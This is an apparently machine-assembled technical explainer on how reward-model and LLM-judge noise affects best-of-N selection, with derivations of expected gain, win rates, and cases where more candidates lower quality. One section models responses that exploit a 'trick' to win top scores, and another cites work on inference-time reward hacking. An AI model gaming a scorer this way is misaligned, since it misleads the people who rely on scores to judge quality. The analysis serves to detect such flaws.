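# Reward-Model Noise in Best-of-N Selection, and Whether Benchmarks Can Detect Its Effects

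## Best-of-N selection and the kinds of error in a reward score

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without training it further. The model writes N responses to the same prompt, a scoring program rates each one, and the user receives only the response with the highest score. A model that writes a good answer one time in ten will produce at least one good answer in sixteen attempts about 81% of the time, so the extra computing time can greatly improve quality if the scoring program can find the good answer. Errors in the scores determine how often it does, but a benchmark with a few hundred prompts may not be sensitive enough to detect the resulting loss in quality.

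The scoring program is usually a reward model. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines one as a function that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a real number, which is higher for preferable responses to the same prompt. "Preferable" can mean that people like the response more or, in mathematics and coding, that the response is correct. Either way, the number stands in for true quality, which nobody can observe when choosing a response.

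### Selection on one prompt

Suppose a user asks for an explanation of compound interest, and N is 4.

1. The language model samples four responses, A to D, independently of one another. It picks its words partly at random, so the four differ.
2. The scorer reads the prompt together with each response and outputs one number per response.
3. The program returns the response with the largest number and discards the other three. If two responses share the top score, a tie rule decides, often a random draw.

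Suppose the four responses, A to D, have true qualities of 90, 70, 69 and 68 out of 100. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) uses these values on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect scorer picks A, while a random pick averages 74.25, so selection can add at most 15.75 points on average. A scorer's recovery is the share of that gain it achieves. For example, a scorer whose picks average 80 has a recovery of about 37%. Recovery here depends almost entirely on telling A from the rest, because even B and D differ by only two points.

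Developers use best-of-N selection to rerank answers before a user sees them and to pick solutions to mathematics and coding problems. They also use it to produce training data. In one *BEACON* (2025) set-up, a model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a preferred and dispreferred pair for further training. The set-up discards prompts whose 16 responses all get the same score. Scoring errors therefore affect the next model as well as individual replies.

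### Reward models and judges

Two sorts of scorer are common, and they go wrong in different ways. The first is the scalar reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction: take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer, and attach a part that outputs a single number. The training data are pairs of responses to one prompt, with a human label for the better of the two. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability

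P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])),

where x is the prompt and r the reward. Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula. Adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt would fit the data equally well, so the absolute level of a score carries no information from the comparisons.

A scalar reward model involves no random sampling, so it should give the same input the same score every time, and in practice it nearly does. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a post about a test suite for reward models, describes one model that scored five copies of the same text in a single batch at −1.1133 each. Another model, whose code handled batches incorrectly, gave five identical texts scores between −1.98 and −2.74. Smaller numerical effects remain even in correctly built models. On 985 prompts, one strong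 model agreed with the human label 76.4% of the time when it processed texts singly and 77.6% in batches of 20. The post puts the unavoidable error at 1–3% on most results.

The second sort is the judge, a general language model instructed to grade a response and write its verdict as text. Verdicts vary between calls, even at temperature 0, the setting at which the model always takes the most probable next token. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had a judge score transcriptions of table images from 0 to 100 at that setting, and then repeated the scoring three times on 312 of them. All three scores agreed in 68.6% of cases. The highest and lowest of the three differed by 2.58 points on average and by 25 points at most. Even small differences matter when candidates' scores are close. Each table had eight candidate transcriptions,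 and the set of top-scoring candidates was the same in all three rounds for only 41.0% of tables. *Rating Roulette* (2025) also found inconsistent judgments on MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions. The most repeatable judge, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment in all three runs in 61.3% of cases.

### Why only the ranking within a prompt matters

Step 3 above depends only on which score is largest. Doubling all four scores, or adding 20 to each, leaves A on top. Landesberg states as a lemma that applying a strictly increasing function to the scores of one prompt's responses never changes which response scores highest. The function can differ from prompt to prompt. A scorer can therefore give scores that are far too high or too low and still always pick the best response.

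A reward score can also look good overall but select badly. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, and compared the scores with stored reference scores. The correlation across all responses was 0.47. It fell to 0.27 after he subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores. This within-prompt correlation is the one that matters for selection, and recovery was 21%. The overall correlation is higher because some prompts get only weak responses. Both sets of scores are low for those prompts, which raises the overall correlation but doesn't help choose among four responses to the same prompt. When Landesberg recalibrated five judges with increasing functions, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average and recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points, much as the lemma predicts.

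At the other extreme, a scorer could rank every pair of responses correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in Proposition 1 of *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that such a scorer is optimal for best-of-N. It always puts the best of the N candidates first, so no other scorer can do better on any set of candidates, and therefore none can do better on average.

The same scorer can be a poor guide in reinforcement learning, where training repeatedly adjusts the language model towards higher-scoring responses. The size of the gaps between scores matters there, because the adjustments become very small when likely responses all score about the same. Razin and colleagues showed this with a reward they treated as the truth, compressing its values without changing their order. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on the compressed reward improved more slowly, as measured by the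 true reward, than models trained on learned rewards that ranked only 59–66% of pairs correctly. Best-of-N selection would pick the same response with either the compressed or the original reward. How well a reward model works in training is therefore weak evidence of how well it works in best-of-N selection, and vice versa.

Ranking the candidates correctly is enough only if the system must return one of a fixed number of them. A ranking doesn't show whether the top candidate is acceptable. Rho and Lee (2025) point out in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that best-of-N selection can return the least bad of many unacceptable responses. A system that uses the scores to decide whether to keep sampling needs accurate score values as well as a correct ranking.

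### Four kinds of error

The table compares four faulty scorers on the same four responses. The faults are invented and made large enough to change which response is selected.

| Response | True quality | Per-call noise (one call) | Persistent error | Length bias | Coarse scores (grades 1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 100 words | 90 | 78 | 90 | 90 | 3 |
| B, 200 words | 70 | 84 | 93 | 75 | 3 |
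| C, 300 words | 69 | 66 | 69 | 79 | 3 |
| D, 600 words | 68 | 71 | 68 | 93 | 3 |
| Returned | A | B | B | D | any of the four |

**Per-call noise** is variation in the score when the same scorer grades the same response again. In the table, one call scores A at 78 and B at 84. Two more calls might score A at 95 and 97, and B at 62 and 64. The three-call averages are then 90 for A and 70 for B, so A is selected. Real averages will not match the true scores this exactly, but if the calls' errors are independent, averaging k calls divides the variance of the noise by k.

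**Persistent error** is what remains on a given response however often the scorer grades it. Perhaps B contains a confident but wrong formula that the scorer always overrates, so that B gets 93 on every call. A hundred calls would give 93 a hundred times. High repeatability is therefore no evidence of accuracy, and Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, provides a plain case. Two small open models each graded 300 responses three times. One gave three identical scores to 97.3% of responses, the other to 92.3%, yet their correlations with the average human rating were only 0.275 and 0.340. Disagreement among the human raters can hardly be the reason, since any two of the nine correlated at 0.967 on average. The judges were weak by current standards and the responses came from a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, so the figures say little about stronger systems. They do show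 how far apart the two properties can be. (The correlations run across prompts, so they do not measure selection directly.)

**Systematic bias** is also persistent, but it can be predicted from a feature of the response. The scorer in the table adds five points for every hundred words beyond the first hundred, which lifts D, the worst response, to 93. Because this error follows a rule, a developer can estimate it from data and subtract it, but can't do the same for the scorer's one-off mistake about B's formula. A bias harms selection only when the feature varies among responses to the same prompt. Tiwari's two judges scored 23.04 and 9.54 points above the human average, but adding the same bonus to every response would not change any choice. Not every judge favours length. Landesberg looked for a systematic effect of length on his judge's errors and found none. *When the Judge Changes, So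 Does the Measurement* (2026) measures a judge's accuracy separately from its bias towards wordy answers and its tendency to reverse a verdict when two answers swap places.

**Coarse scores** produce ties. If a judge has three grades, each covering a third of the scale, all four responses get a 3 and a random pick averages 74.25. Ties can also be common on a scale that looks fine-grained. Landesberg's judge could use any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them, and 66.5% of pairs of similar candidates tied, against 16.1% in the reference scores. He blames the small number of levels, but his own simulation casts doubt on that as a full explanation. Moving from continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while moving to five levels lowered it to 40.8%. The judge probably gave most responses to a prompt the same few scores. It could often tell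 tied responses apart when asked directly which was better. On 3,662 tied pairs where the reference had a preference, it gave a definite answer 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy.

Ties also make the result depend on the tie-breaking rule. On one of Kim's two datasets, picking the earliest of the top-scoring candidates beat a random pick from all eight, while picking the latest did worse than random, although both rules used the same scores. The candidates were successive revisions of one output, and revisions on that dataset tended to get worse, so the "earliest" rule used information that did not come from the judge.

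Averaging over repeated calls can remove per-call noise, but not persistent error or systematic bias, which recur in every call. It can also break ties caused by coarse scores, but only if the judge's grades vary between calls. For example, a response near the border between grades 2 and 3 will sometimes get a 2, while A, well inside the top grade, almost always gets a 3, so their averages differ. A scalar reward model has almost no per-call noise, so scoring the same response with it twice gains almost nothing.

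### The scorer that selects and the judge that grades

To find out whether selection has helped, an evaluator usually compares the selected responses with those of a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the selected response is preferred, with ties usually counting as half. A system that wins on 260 of 500 prompts, ties on 40 and loses on 200 has a win rate of (260 + 20) / 500, or 56%. In benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, another language model judges which response is better, so "judge noise" can refer to errors in either the reward model that selects responses or the model that evaluates them.

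Noise in the reward model that selects a response can change which response the user receives. If that response is worse, a perfect judge would record the loss. Noise in the judge that grades the responses affects only the measurement. Suppose the selected response is better than the one it is compared with on 60% of prompts, with no ties, and the judge reverses one verdict in ten at random. The expected win rate is then 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%. Testing more prompts reduces the random variation around 58% but does not correct the average to 60%.

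Random errors in individual scores cancel when an evaluator averages over many prompts to compare whole models, as Landesberg notes. They do not cancel in selection, because each prompt is a single decision. A judge may therefore be adequate for grading a benchmark but poor at choosing responses. Even in grading, the noise can be as large as the differences between models. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, the grading judge repeated each verdict ten times on 200 items per task. The 95% intervals were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about the size of the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

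A careful experiment uses different models to select responses and to grade them. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), a newly trained reward model picks one of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and two other reward models grade the picks. If the same model did both, its grades would count its persistent errors as quality. The scorer that gives B 93 and A 90 would select B, grade it above A, and record an improvement even though B was 20 points worse for the user.

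## How much quality independent noise costs

If a scorer has no systematic bias, never produces ties, and makes only random errors of the same typical size on every response, it achieves a fixed share of the possible gain, equal to the within-prompt correlation. This holds whether the errors vary from call to call or are persistent mistakes about particular responses, because both have the same effect when each response is scored only once.

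### The expected quality of the selected response

In the running example, a model writes 16 responses to a prompt. The true quality of its responses follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 60 points and a standard deviation s of 10, so about two-thirds of responses fall between 50 and 70. Each response's score equals its true quality plus an independent normal error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation n. Here n is also 10, so the noise and quality variances are equal. Only errors that differ between responses count towards n.

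The correlation between score and quality among these responses is

ρ = s / √(s² + n²),

which here is 10 / √200, or 0.71. The expected quality of the selected response follows in three steps.

1. Scores vary more than quality does, because they contain both quality and error. Their standard deviation is √200, or 14.1 points. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the winning score averages 60 + 25 = 85.
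2. A high score comes partly from quality and partly from luck. When both are normal, a response that scores d points above the mean is on average ρ² × d points better than the mean. Here ρ² is one half.
3. The selected response is therefore 12.5 points better than a random one, with an expected quality of 72.5. The other 12.5 points of its score are error.

A perfect scorer would return the highest-quality response, whose quality averages 77.7. Recovery is therefore 12.5 / 17.7, or 71%, which equals ρ.

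This is not a coincidence of the example. Let M_N be the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top score lies (s/ρ) × M_N above the mean on average, and multiplying by ρ² gives

expected gain over a random response = ρ × s × M_N.

Perfect selection gains s × M_N, and selection with a noisy scorer gains ρ times that, whatever the value of N. A scorer with a correlation of 0.71 therefore recovers 71% of the possible gain with either 4 or 64 candidates.

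Landesberg derives this result in an appendix and uses it as a baseline. His judge recovered 21% of the gain, less than the 27% predicted by its correlation of 0.27, and he attributes the gap to ties, unusual tails and noise that varies with quality. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reach the same formula from a different model, in which the scorer measures the relevant features of a response correctly but its score also depends on irrelevant ones. The share of the gain lost is then 1 − 1/√(1 + n²/s²), which is 29% in the running example. They describe the model as simplified, and it can't explain their own experiments with mathematics problems, where accuracy rose and then fell as N grew.

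Noise also makes the quality of the selected response less predictable. Statisticians call this quality the concomitant of the top score, and *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) quotes formulas for its mean and variance from earlier work by David and Galambos. In the running example, its standard deviation is about 8 points, compared with 5.4 under perfect selection. The system returns a response worse than the model's average about once in 17 prompts. A perfect scorer would do so only when all 16 responses were below average, about once in 65,000 prompts.

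The loss depends on the prompt as well as the scorer. If n stays at 10 but the responses to another prompt are more alike, with s at only 5, the correlation falls to 0.45 and the expected gain from 16 candidates falls from 12.5 points to 3.9. Halving the spread of quality cuts the gain by more than two-thirds because there is less to gain and selection captures a smaller share of it.

### More candidates and less noise

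*Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022), a blog post with short code for the calculation, gives an exact integral for M_N:

M_N = N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx,

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of it that lies below x. The factor Φ(x)^(N−1) is the probability that the other N − 1 draws all fall below x. Tables of these values long predate language models: Harter (1961) reports that Fisher and Yates published them to two decimal places in 1938, for samples of up to 50.

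The table gives the expected gain over a random response, in units of s, computed by evaluating the integral numerically. The top row is M_N.

| ρ | Noise variance ÷ quality variance | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no noise) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 2.34 |
| 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.86 | 2.11 |
| 0.71 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.66 |
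| 0.50 | 3 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| 0.27 | 12.7 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Noise with nearly a quarter of the variance of quality reduces the gain from selection by only 10%. But a scorer whose correlation with quality is 0.27, like Landesberg's judge, gains less from choosing among 16 candidates than a perfect scorer gains from choosing between two.

Returns from extra candidates diminish in every row. Without noise, going from 4 to 16 candidates adds 0.74 s, and going from 16 to 64 adds 0.58 s but takes four times as many additional candidates. Yu and colleagues quote the standard bound for this growth, M_N ≤ √(2 log N), with the natural logarithm. The bound is loose at practical sizes. It gives 2.35 at N = 16, where the true value is 1.77, and 2.88 at N = 64, where the true value is 2.34. It is more useful for showing how slowly the gain grows than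 for estimating the gain.

A developer can also express the loss as wasted candidates. The running example gains 1.25 s from 16 noisy candidates. A perfect scorer gains 1.16 s from five candidates and 1.27 s from six, so the 16 noisy candidates are worth about 5.8 scored without noise. For readers without a table, Chen and Tyler (1999) approximate M_N by Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/N)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Solving for N gives the equivalent number of noiseless candidates directly:

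equivalent N ≈ log 0.5264 / log Φ(ρ × M_N).

For the running example this comes to 5.7, close to the exact answer. (The approximation is poor below about three candidates.)

Noise wastes a larger share of the candidates as N grows, even though recovery stays at 71%, because M_N grows slowly. Sixty-four noisy candidates are equivalent to about 12.7 noiseless ones, and 1,024 are equivalent to fewer than 60. If the square-root bound were exact, N noisy candidates would be equivalent to N^(ρ²) noiseless ones, which is √N in the running example. The true numbers are higher than √N at these sizes, but they also become a smaller fraction of N as N grows.

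The noisy scorer would need about 97 candidates to match perfect selection from 16. Reducing the noise is often a better use of effort than adding candidates. In the running example, halving the noise variance raises ρ from 0.71 to 0.82 and the gain from 1.25 s to 1.44 s. The original scorer would need about 30 candidates instead of 16 to reach 1.44 s. Whether reducing the noise takes less effort than adding candidates depends on how much of the noise the developer can remove.

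### From quality to win rates

Benchmarks usually report win rates, so it is useful to express these gains that way. The simplest opponent is a single fresh response from the same model to the same prompt. With perfect selection, the win rate does not depend on whether quality follows a bell curve. The opponent wins only if it is the best of all N + 1 responses, and each response is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(N + 1). The selected response wins with probability N/(N + 1), which is 80% for N = 4, 94.1% for N = 16 and 98.5% for N = 64.

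Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, prove this formula for the case where no two responses have equal quality. They prefer win rates to average reward because preference data establish only which response is better, not by how much. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-N with a learned reward model is close to the best possible use of the samples when the aim is a high win rate, but not when the aim is a high average reward.

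*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that N/(N + 1) becomes an upper limit on the win rate when answers can tie. The win rate can be well below that limit when answers are simply right or wrong. If a model is right 30% of the time, perfect selection from 16 answers returns a right one 99.7% of the time. The selected answer's win rate against a fresh answer is only 84.8%, because the fresh answer is also right 30% of the time and those comparisons are almost all ties.

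Noise needs one more calculation. Measure quality in units of s from the prompt's average, and let T be the maximum of N standard normal draws. The selected response has quality ρT plus an independent normal remainder with variance 1 − ρ². The fresh response adds a further variance of 1 to the difference between them. The win rate is therefore the average, over all values of T, of

Φ(ρT / √(2 − ρ²)).

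For the running example, numerical integration gives 83.5%. The next table sets it beside perfect selection at three values of N.

| N | Gain, perfect scorer | Gain, ρ = 0.71 | Win rate, perfect scorer | Win rate, ρ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 s | 0.73 s | 80.0% | 70.9% |
| 16 | 1.77 s | 1.25 s | 94.1% | 83.5% |
| 64 | 2.34 s | 1.66 s | 98.5% | 90.5% |

At N = 16, the win rate is 90.9% when the correlation is 0.9, 74.3% when it is 0.5 and 63.4% when it is 0.27. So a poor scorer can still produce a win rate well above 50%, and a reader who sees 63% might not realise that perfect selection from the same candidates would have reached 94%.

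The win rate lost to noise does not track the quality lost. Between N = 16 and N = 64, the quality lost grows from 0.52 s to 0.69 s, while the win rate lost shrinks from 10.6 points to 8.0. This happens because a win rate can't exceed 100%. Suppose a second model's responses vary as much as the first model's but are better on average. If they are better by 0.5 s, the second model wins 63.8% of comparisons. Further steps of 0.5 s raise its win rate to 76.0%, 85.6%, 92.1% and 96.1%. The first step adds almost 14 points and the fifth adds only 4, because by then few losses remain to turn into wins.

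An improvement in the reward model that raises quality by 0.2 s will move the win rate much more against a baseline of similar strength than against one the system already beats 95% of the time. Random variation in the win rate is also smaller near 100%, which offsets part of this loss of sensitivity. A fixed baseline from another model can be stronger or weaker than a fresh response, so the percentages in the table do not apply to it directly.

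The equivalent number of noiseless candidates also depends on whether we match average quality or win rate. A perfect scorer would need 5.8 candidates to match the noisy scorer's average quality, but only about five to match its win rate of 83.5%. The noisy scorer's selections vary more in quality, and its very good selections don't win enough extra comparisons to offset the ones its occasional bad selections lose.

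### Which conclusions depend on which assumptions

The calculation assumes that quality and errors are both normally distributed, that the errors are independent of quality, and that their spread is the same for all responses. Different results depend on different subsets of these assumptions.

The constant recovery depends on quality being normally distributed. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so even the 64th candidate could be much better than all the others. Many real measures have a limit, such as full marks on a test. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if quality has an upper limit and the errors are normal and independent of quality, the average quality of the selected response approaches that limit as N grows. Perfect selection approaches the same limit, so recovery rises towards 100% instead of staying at ρ.

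The rise can be slow. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) examined a multiple-choice mathematics question that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered correctly 30% of the time. The reward model's scores for right and wrong answers overlapped, and best-of-N stayed below 80% correct even for large N. Perfect selection would have been right nearly always, so recovery stayed below about 71%. This result alone doesn't show that the errors were not normal, because two overlapping normal curves of equal width can also keep success below 80% for hundreds of candidates. The question was not a rare case, since best-of-64 succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time on about 175 of 500 questions from the same benchmark. On those questions, the candidates often included a right answer that the reward model did not reliably pick.

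The conclusion that extra candidates never reduce average quality also holds when quality is not normally distributed. Gui, Shao and colleagues show it for any bounded distribution of quality, provided that the errors are independent of quality and log-concave. Log-concave means that the logarithm of the errors' density curve never bends upwards, which rules out tails heavier than exponential and curves with two separate peaks. Normal errors meet this condition, so a higher score always indicates higher expected quality, and the winner of a larger set is at least as good on average. With heavier tails, an extreme score can indicate an extreme error, and the gain eventually disappears.

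Whether the noise is equal across responses matters at least as much. If errors are larger on bad responses, selection can do worse than a random choice even when every error is normally distributed. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a version of this result for answers that are either right or wrong. If wrong answers have a lower average score but a wider spread, accuracy rises and then falls as N grows. In *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (2023), a few very noisy candidates are enough to make the highest-scoring option worth little more than an average one.

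Win rates are less sensitive to the distribution of quality than averages are. A win rate depends only on which response is better, so rescaling quality without changing the order of the responses leaves it unchanged. Rescaling the scores in the same way doesn't change which response is selected. The 83.5% figure therefore holds whenever such rescalings can make quality and scores jointly normal with a correlation of 0.71, even if neither is normally distributed as recorded. Right-or-wrong answers don't meet this condition because no rescaling can remove their ties.

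## When more candidates stop helping or do harm

When reward-model errors are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra candidate improves the selected response on average. Other errors can cancel that benefit or even reverse it, in which case best-of-64 can return worse responses than best-of-8. The outcome depends mostly on the responses with the highest scores, because selection returns those more often as N grows.

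### Quality at each score rank

A response at quantile u = 0.95 scores higher than 95% of the responses a model might write to the same prompt. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of the responses at quantile u. In the running example, Q is 60 points at the median, 71.6 at the 95th percentile and 76.4 at the 99th.

A candidate at quantile u wins if the other N − 1 candidates all fall below u, which happens with probability u^(N−1). Any of the N candidates could be the winner, so the expected quality of the selected response is

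V_N = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

Gui and colleagues base *Whether or Where?* on this identity and credit the underlying set-up to Khalaf and colleagues' *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). The scorer affects the result only through Q.

Selection weights each quantile u by the factor N u^(N−1). The total weight above the 99th percentile is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 15% for 16 candidates and 47% for 64. So nearly half the responses that best-of-64 returns score in the top 1%.

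Suppose the scorer in the running example has one flaw. Some responses contain a trick that puts them in the top 1% of scores, and the responses in that top 1% have an average quality of only 40. Q is unchanged below the top 1%.

| N | Weight on the top 1% | Expected quality without the flaw | Expected quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 60.0 | 59.6 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 67.3 | 65.7 |
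| 8 | 7.7% | 70.1 | 67.1 |
| 16 | 14.9% | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| 64 | 47.4% | 76.6 | 58.0 |

The flawed scorer does best with 10 candidates, and with 64 it does worse than picking a response at random. Yet measuring how often it ranks pairs of responses correctly would barely reveal the flaw, because only about 2% of random pairs include a response from the top 1%.

Adding a candidate changes the outcome only if the newcomer outscores the current winner. The newcomer then replaces a response at one quantile with a response at a higher one. If Q never falls as u rises, the replacement is at least as good on average, so V_N can't fall either. Gui and colleagues write the value of one more candidate as

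V_(N+1) − V_N = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

Here u^N is the probability that the current winner is below quantile u, and 1 − u is the probability that the new candidate is above it. Their product is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so the value of the 17th candidate depends mainly on whether Q is rising or falling near the 94th percentile, and the value of the 65th on whether it is rising or falling near the 98.5th.

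They also prove that V_N never has more turning points than Q. If Q rises to one peak and then falls, V_N does the same, and a developer can stop at the first N where another candidate doesn't increase V_N. This rule is less safe for an average over many prompts, because easy prompts might peak early and hard ones late, so the averaged curve can dip and then rise again.

A developer can estimate V_N for every N up to 32 from a single pool of 32 responses per prompt, provided each response has a score and its quality is known. Best-of-16 draws 16 of the 32 at random, which includes the top-scoring response half the time, and that response then wins. The second-ranked response wins 26% of the time, and similar arithmetic gives the chance for every other rank. Averaging the responses' quality, weighted by their chances of winning, gives the exact expected result of best-of-16 for that pool.

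### What an extreme score reveals

Whether Q starts to fall depends on what produces extreme scores. Suppose a score is true quality plus an independent error, and quality has an upper limit. A very high score could come from a good response with a large error or a poor response with an even larger one. The shape of the error distribution determines how much more likely the good response is.

In this example, half of a model's answers are right. Each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores 0, with an error added to every score. For four error distributions, the table shows what share of answers with a given score are right. The first three distributions have a scale of 1. In the last row, the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones.

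| Errors | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 75% | 68% | 60% |
| Normal, larger on wrong answers | 67% | 45% | 1.5% | under 0.1% |

More candidates mean higher winning scores, so a growing N moves the result towards the right of the table.

Normally distributed errors become rarer at an increasing rate as they get larger. To score 5, a right answer needs an error of 4 and a wrong answer needs an error of 5, which is 90 times rarer. At a score of 10, the error a wrong answer needs is over 13,000 times rarer than the one a right answer needs. The highest scores therefore come almost entirely from right answers, and accuracy keeps rising towards 100%, though slowly. When quality instead varies continuously up to a limit, the gap between the selected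 answer's quality and that limit eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log N), so halving it requires raising N to the fourth power.

Laplace errors have an exponential tail. Here, an error one unit larger is about 2.7 times rarer, whether the error grows from 1 to 2 or from 9 to 10. Any given high score is therefore 2.7 times as likely to come from a right answer as from a wrong one, which limits accuracy to 73%. By N = 16, accuracy is already within 0.2 percentage points of that limit, so further candidates raise the winning score but barely improve accuracy.

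With heavy-tailed errors, such as those from a Student's t distribution, very large errors are not much rarer than slightly smaller ones. An error of 10 is only a third less likely than an error of 9. So a score of 10 is weak evidence that the answer is right, and a score of 100 is almost no evidence. As N grows, the selected answer eventually becomes no better than a random one. In this example, accuracy reaches about 72% at 11 candidates, where Gui and colleagues locate the peak, and falls to about 58% at 1,000. Heavier tails move the peak to a smaller N. The best N is 5 with one degree of freedom and between 22 and 24 with five. In these cases, tripling the size of the errors hardly moved the peak, although it would make selection less useful at every N.

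The last row ends below random choice. A score of 5 is four standard deviations above the mean for right answers but only 2.5 above the mean for wrong ones, so nearly all the answers that score 5 are wrong. As scores grow, the wrong answers' wider spread increasingly outweighs the right answers' one-point higher mean. For quality that varies continuously, Gui and colleagues prove that the selected response's quality approaches the level where the scorer's errors are largest. Selection with a large enough N therefore returns the worst responses if the errors are largest on those, whereas extra candidates are especially useful if the errors are largest on the best responses.

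A developer can check which kind of tail the errors have by plotting, on a logarithmic scale, the share of wrong answers that score above each level. A line that steepens indicates tails like those of a normal distribution, a straight line indicates exponential tails, and one that flattens indicates heavy tails. This check works only if the errors are independent of quality, which may well not be true of a reward model that is fooled by particular tricks. For tasks with right and wrong answers, it is safer to compare the two groups directly at the top of the score range. If the share of wrong answers there exceeds the model's usual error rate, Q has fallen below its average, whatever the cause.

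### Defects too rare to notice

Even a direct comparison is informative only within the range the data cover. Suppose a flaw affects only the top fraction d of scores. Best-of-N selects a candidate from that region with probability 1 − (1 − d)^N, which is at most N × d. The flaw can therefore change expected quality by at most that probability times the range of quality.

If quality runs from 0 to 100 and the flaw affects the top thousandth of scores, it changes the average result of best-of-16 by at most 1.6 points. At N = 1,000, the probability that at least one candidate scores in that range is 63%, so the average loss could be up to 63 points. In general, the flaw has little effect until N approaches 1/d, where d is the fraction of scores affected.

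A rising curve is therefore no evidence about larger values of N. Gui and colleagues prove that for any curve measured up to some N, another curve exists that matches it arbitrarily closely up to that N but later falls back to the average it would get by choosing at random. A reward model whose selections improve steadily up to 32 candidates may select even better responses from 1,000, or it may do no better than chance.

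Rare heavy-tailed errors behave the same way. Suppose one score in 1,000 has a heavy-tailed error and the rest have normally distributed errors. At N = 16, a set of candidates usually contains no heavy-tailed errors, so they rarely affect selection. As N grows, they come to account for nearly all the highest scores, and the selected response returns to average quality. Halving the frequency of these errors roughly doubles the N at which they begin to matter but doesn't change the eventual result.

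### Guarantees when only the average error is known

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what best-of-N can guarantee when a developer knows how large a reward model's errors are on average but not how they are distributed. It measures best-of-N's regret, the average true reward of some better way of answering (the comparator) minus that of the selected responses. The reward model's error, ε², is the average squared difference between its score and the true reward over responses the language model normally writes.

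The guarantee also depends on coverage, which measures how well the model's responses include the comparator's. Each response has a ratio, its probability under the comparator divided by its probability under the model, and coverage C is the average of this ratio over the comparator's responses. If the comparator picks at random from the best tenth of the model's responses, each is ten times as likely as it was under the model, so C is 10. A model that rarely writes good responses has a large C and needs more candidates.

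Up to a constant factor, and once N is large enough relative to C, the regret of best-of-N is at most

R × C × log(R/ε) / N + √N × ε,

where R is the highest possible reward. The first part shrinks as N grows, because more candidates are more likely to include a good one. The second grows with N, because best-of-N can make any response up to N times as likely as it was under the model. If the scorer makes its largest errors on those responses, the average squared error among selected responses can be N times the usual figure, and its square root is √N × ε.

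To see what the worst case looks like, suppose ε is 10 points on a 100-point scale.

- At N = 16, the scorer might be perfect on 15 responses in 16 and overrate the other by 40 points. The average squared error is 40²/16 = 100, so ε is 10. A set of 16 candidates contains at least one of the overrated responses 64% of the time.
- At N = 64, the scorer might overrate one response in 64 by 80 points. The average squared error is again 100, and a set of 64 again contains an overrated response about 64% of the time.

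Both cases have the same average error, but in the second it is concentrated in fewer, larger mistakes. The normal noise in the running example also has ε equal to 10 points, yet at N = 16 the loss relative to perfect selection is only 5.2 points. The 40-point loss that the bound allows would require the errors to fall on the responses where they are most likely to affect selection.

Huang and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every N, so a better analysis could not remove the growth with N from the guarantee. But the proof can use a different hard case for each N, so it doesn't imply that any particular reward model gets steadily worse in proportion to √N.

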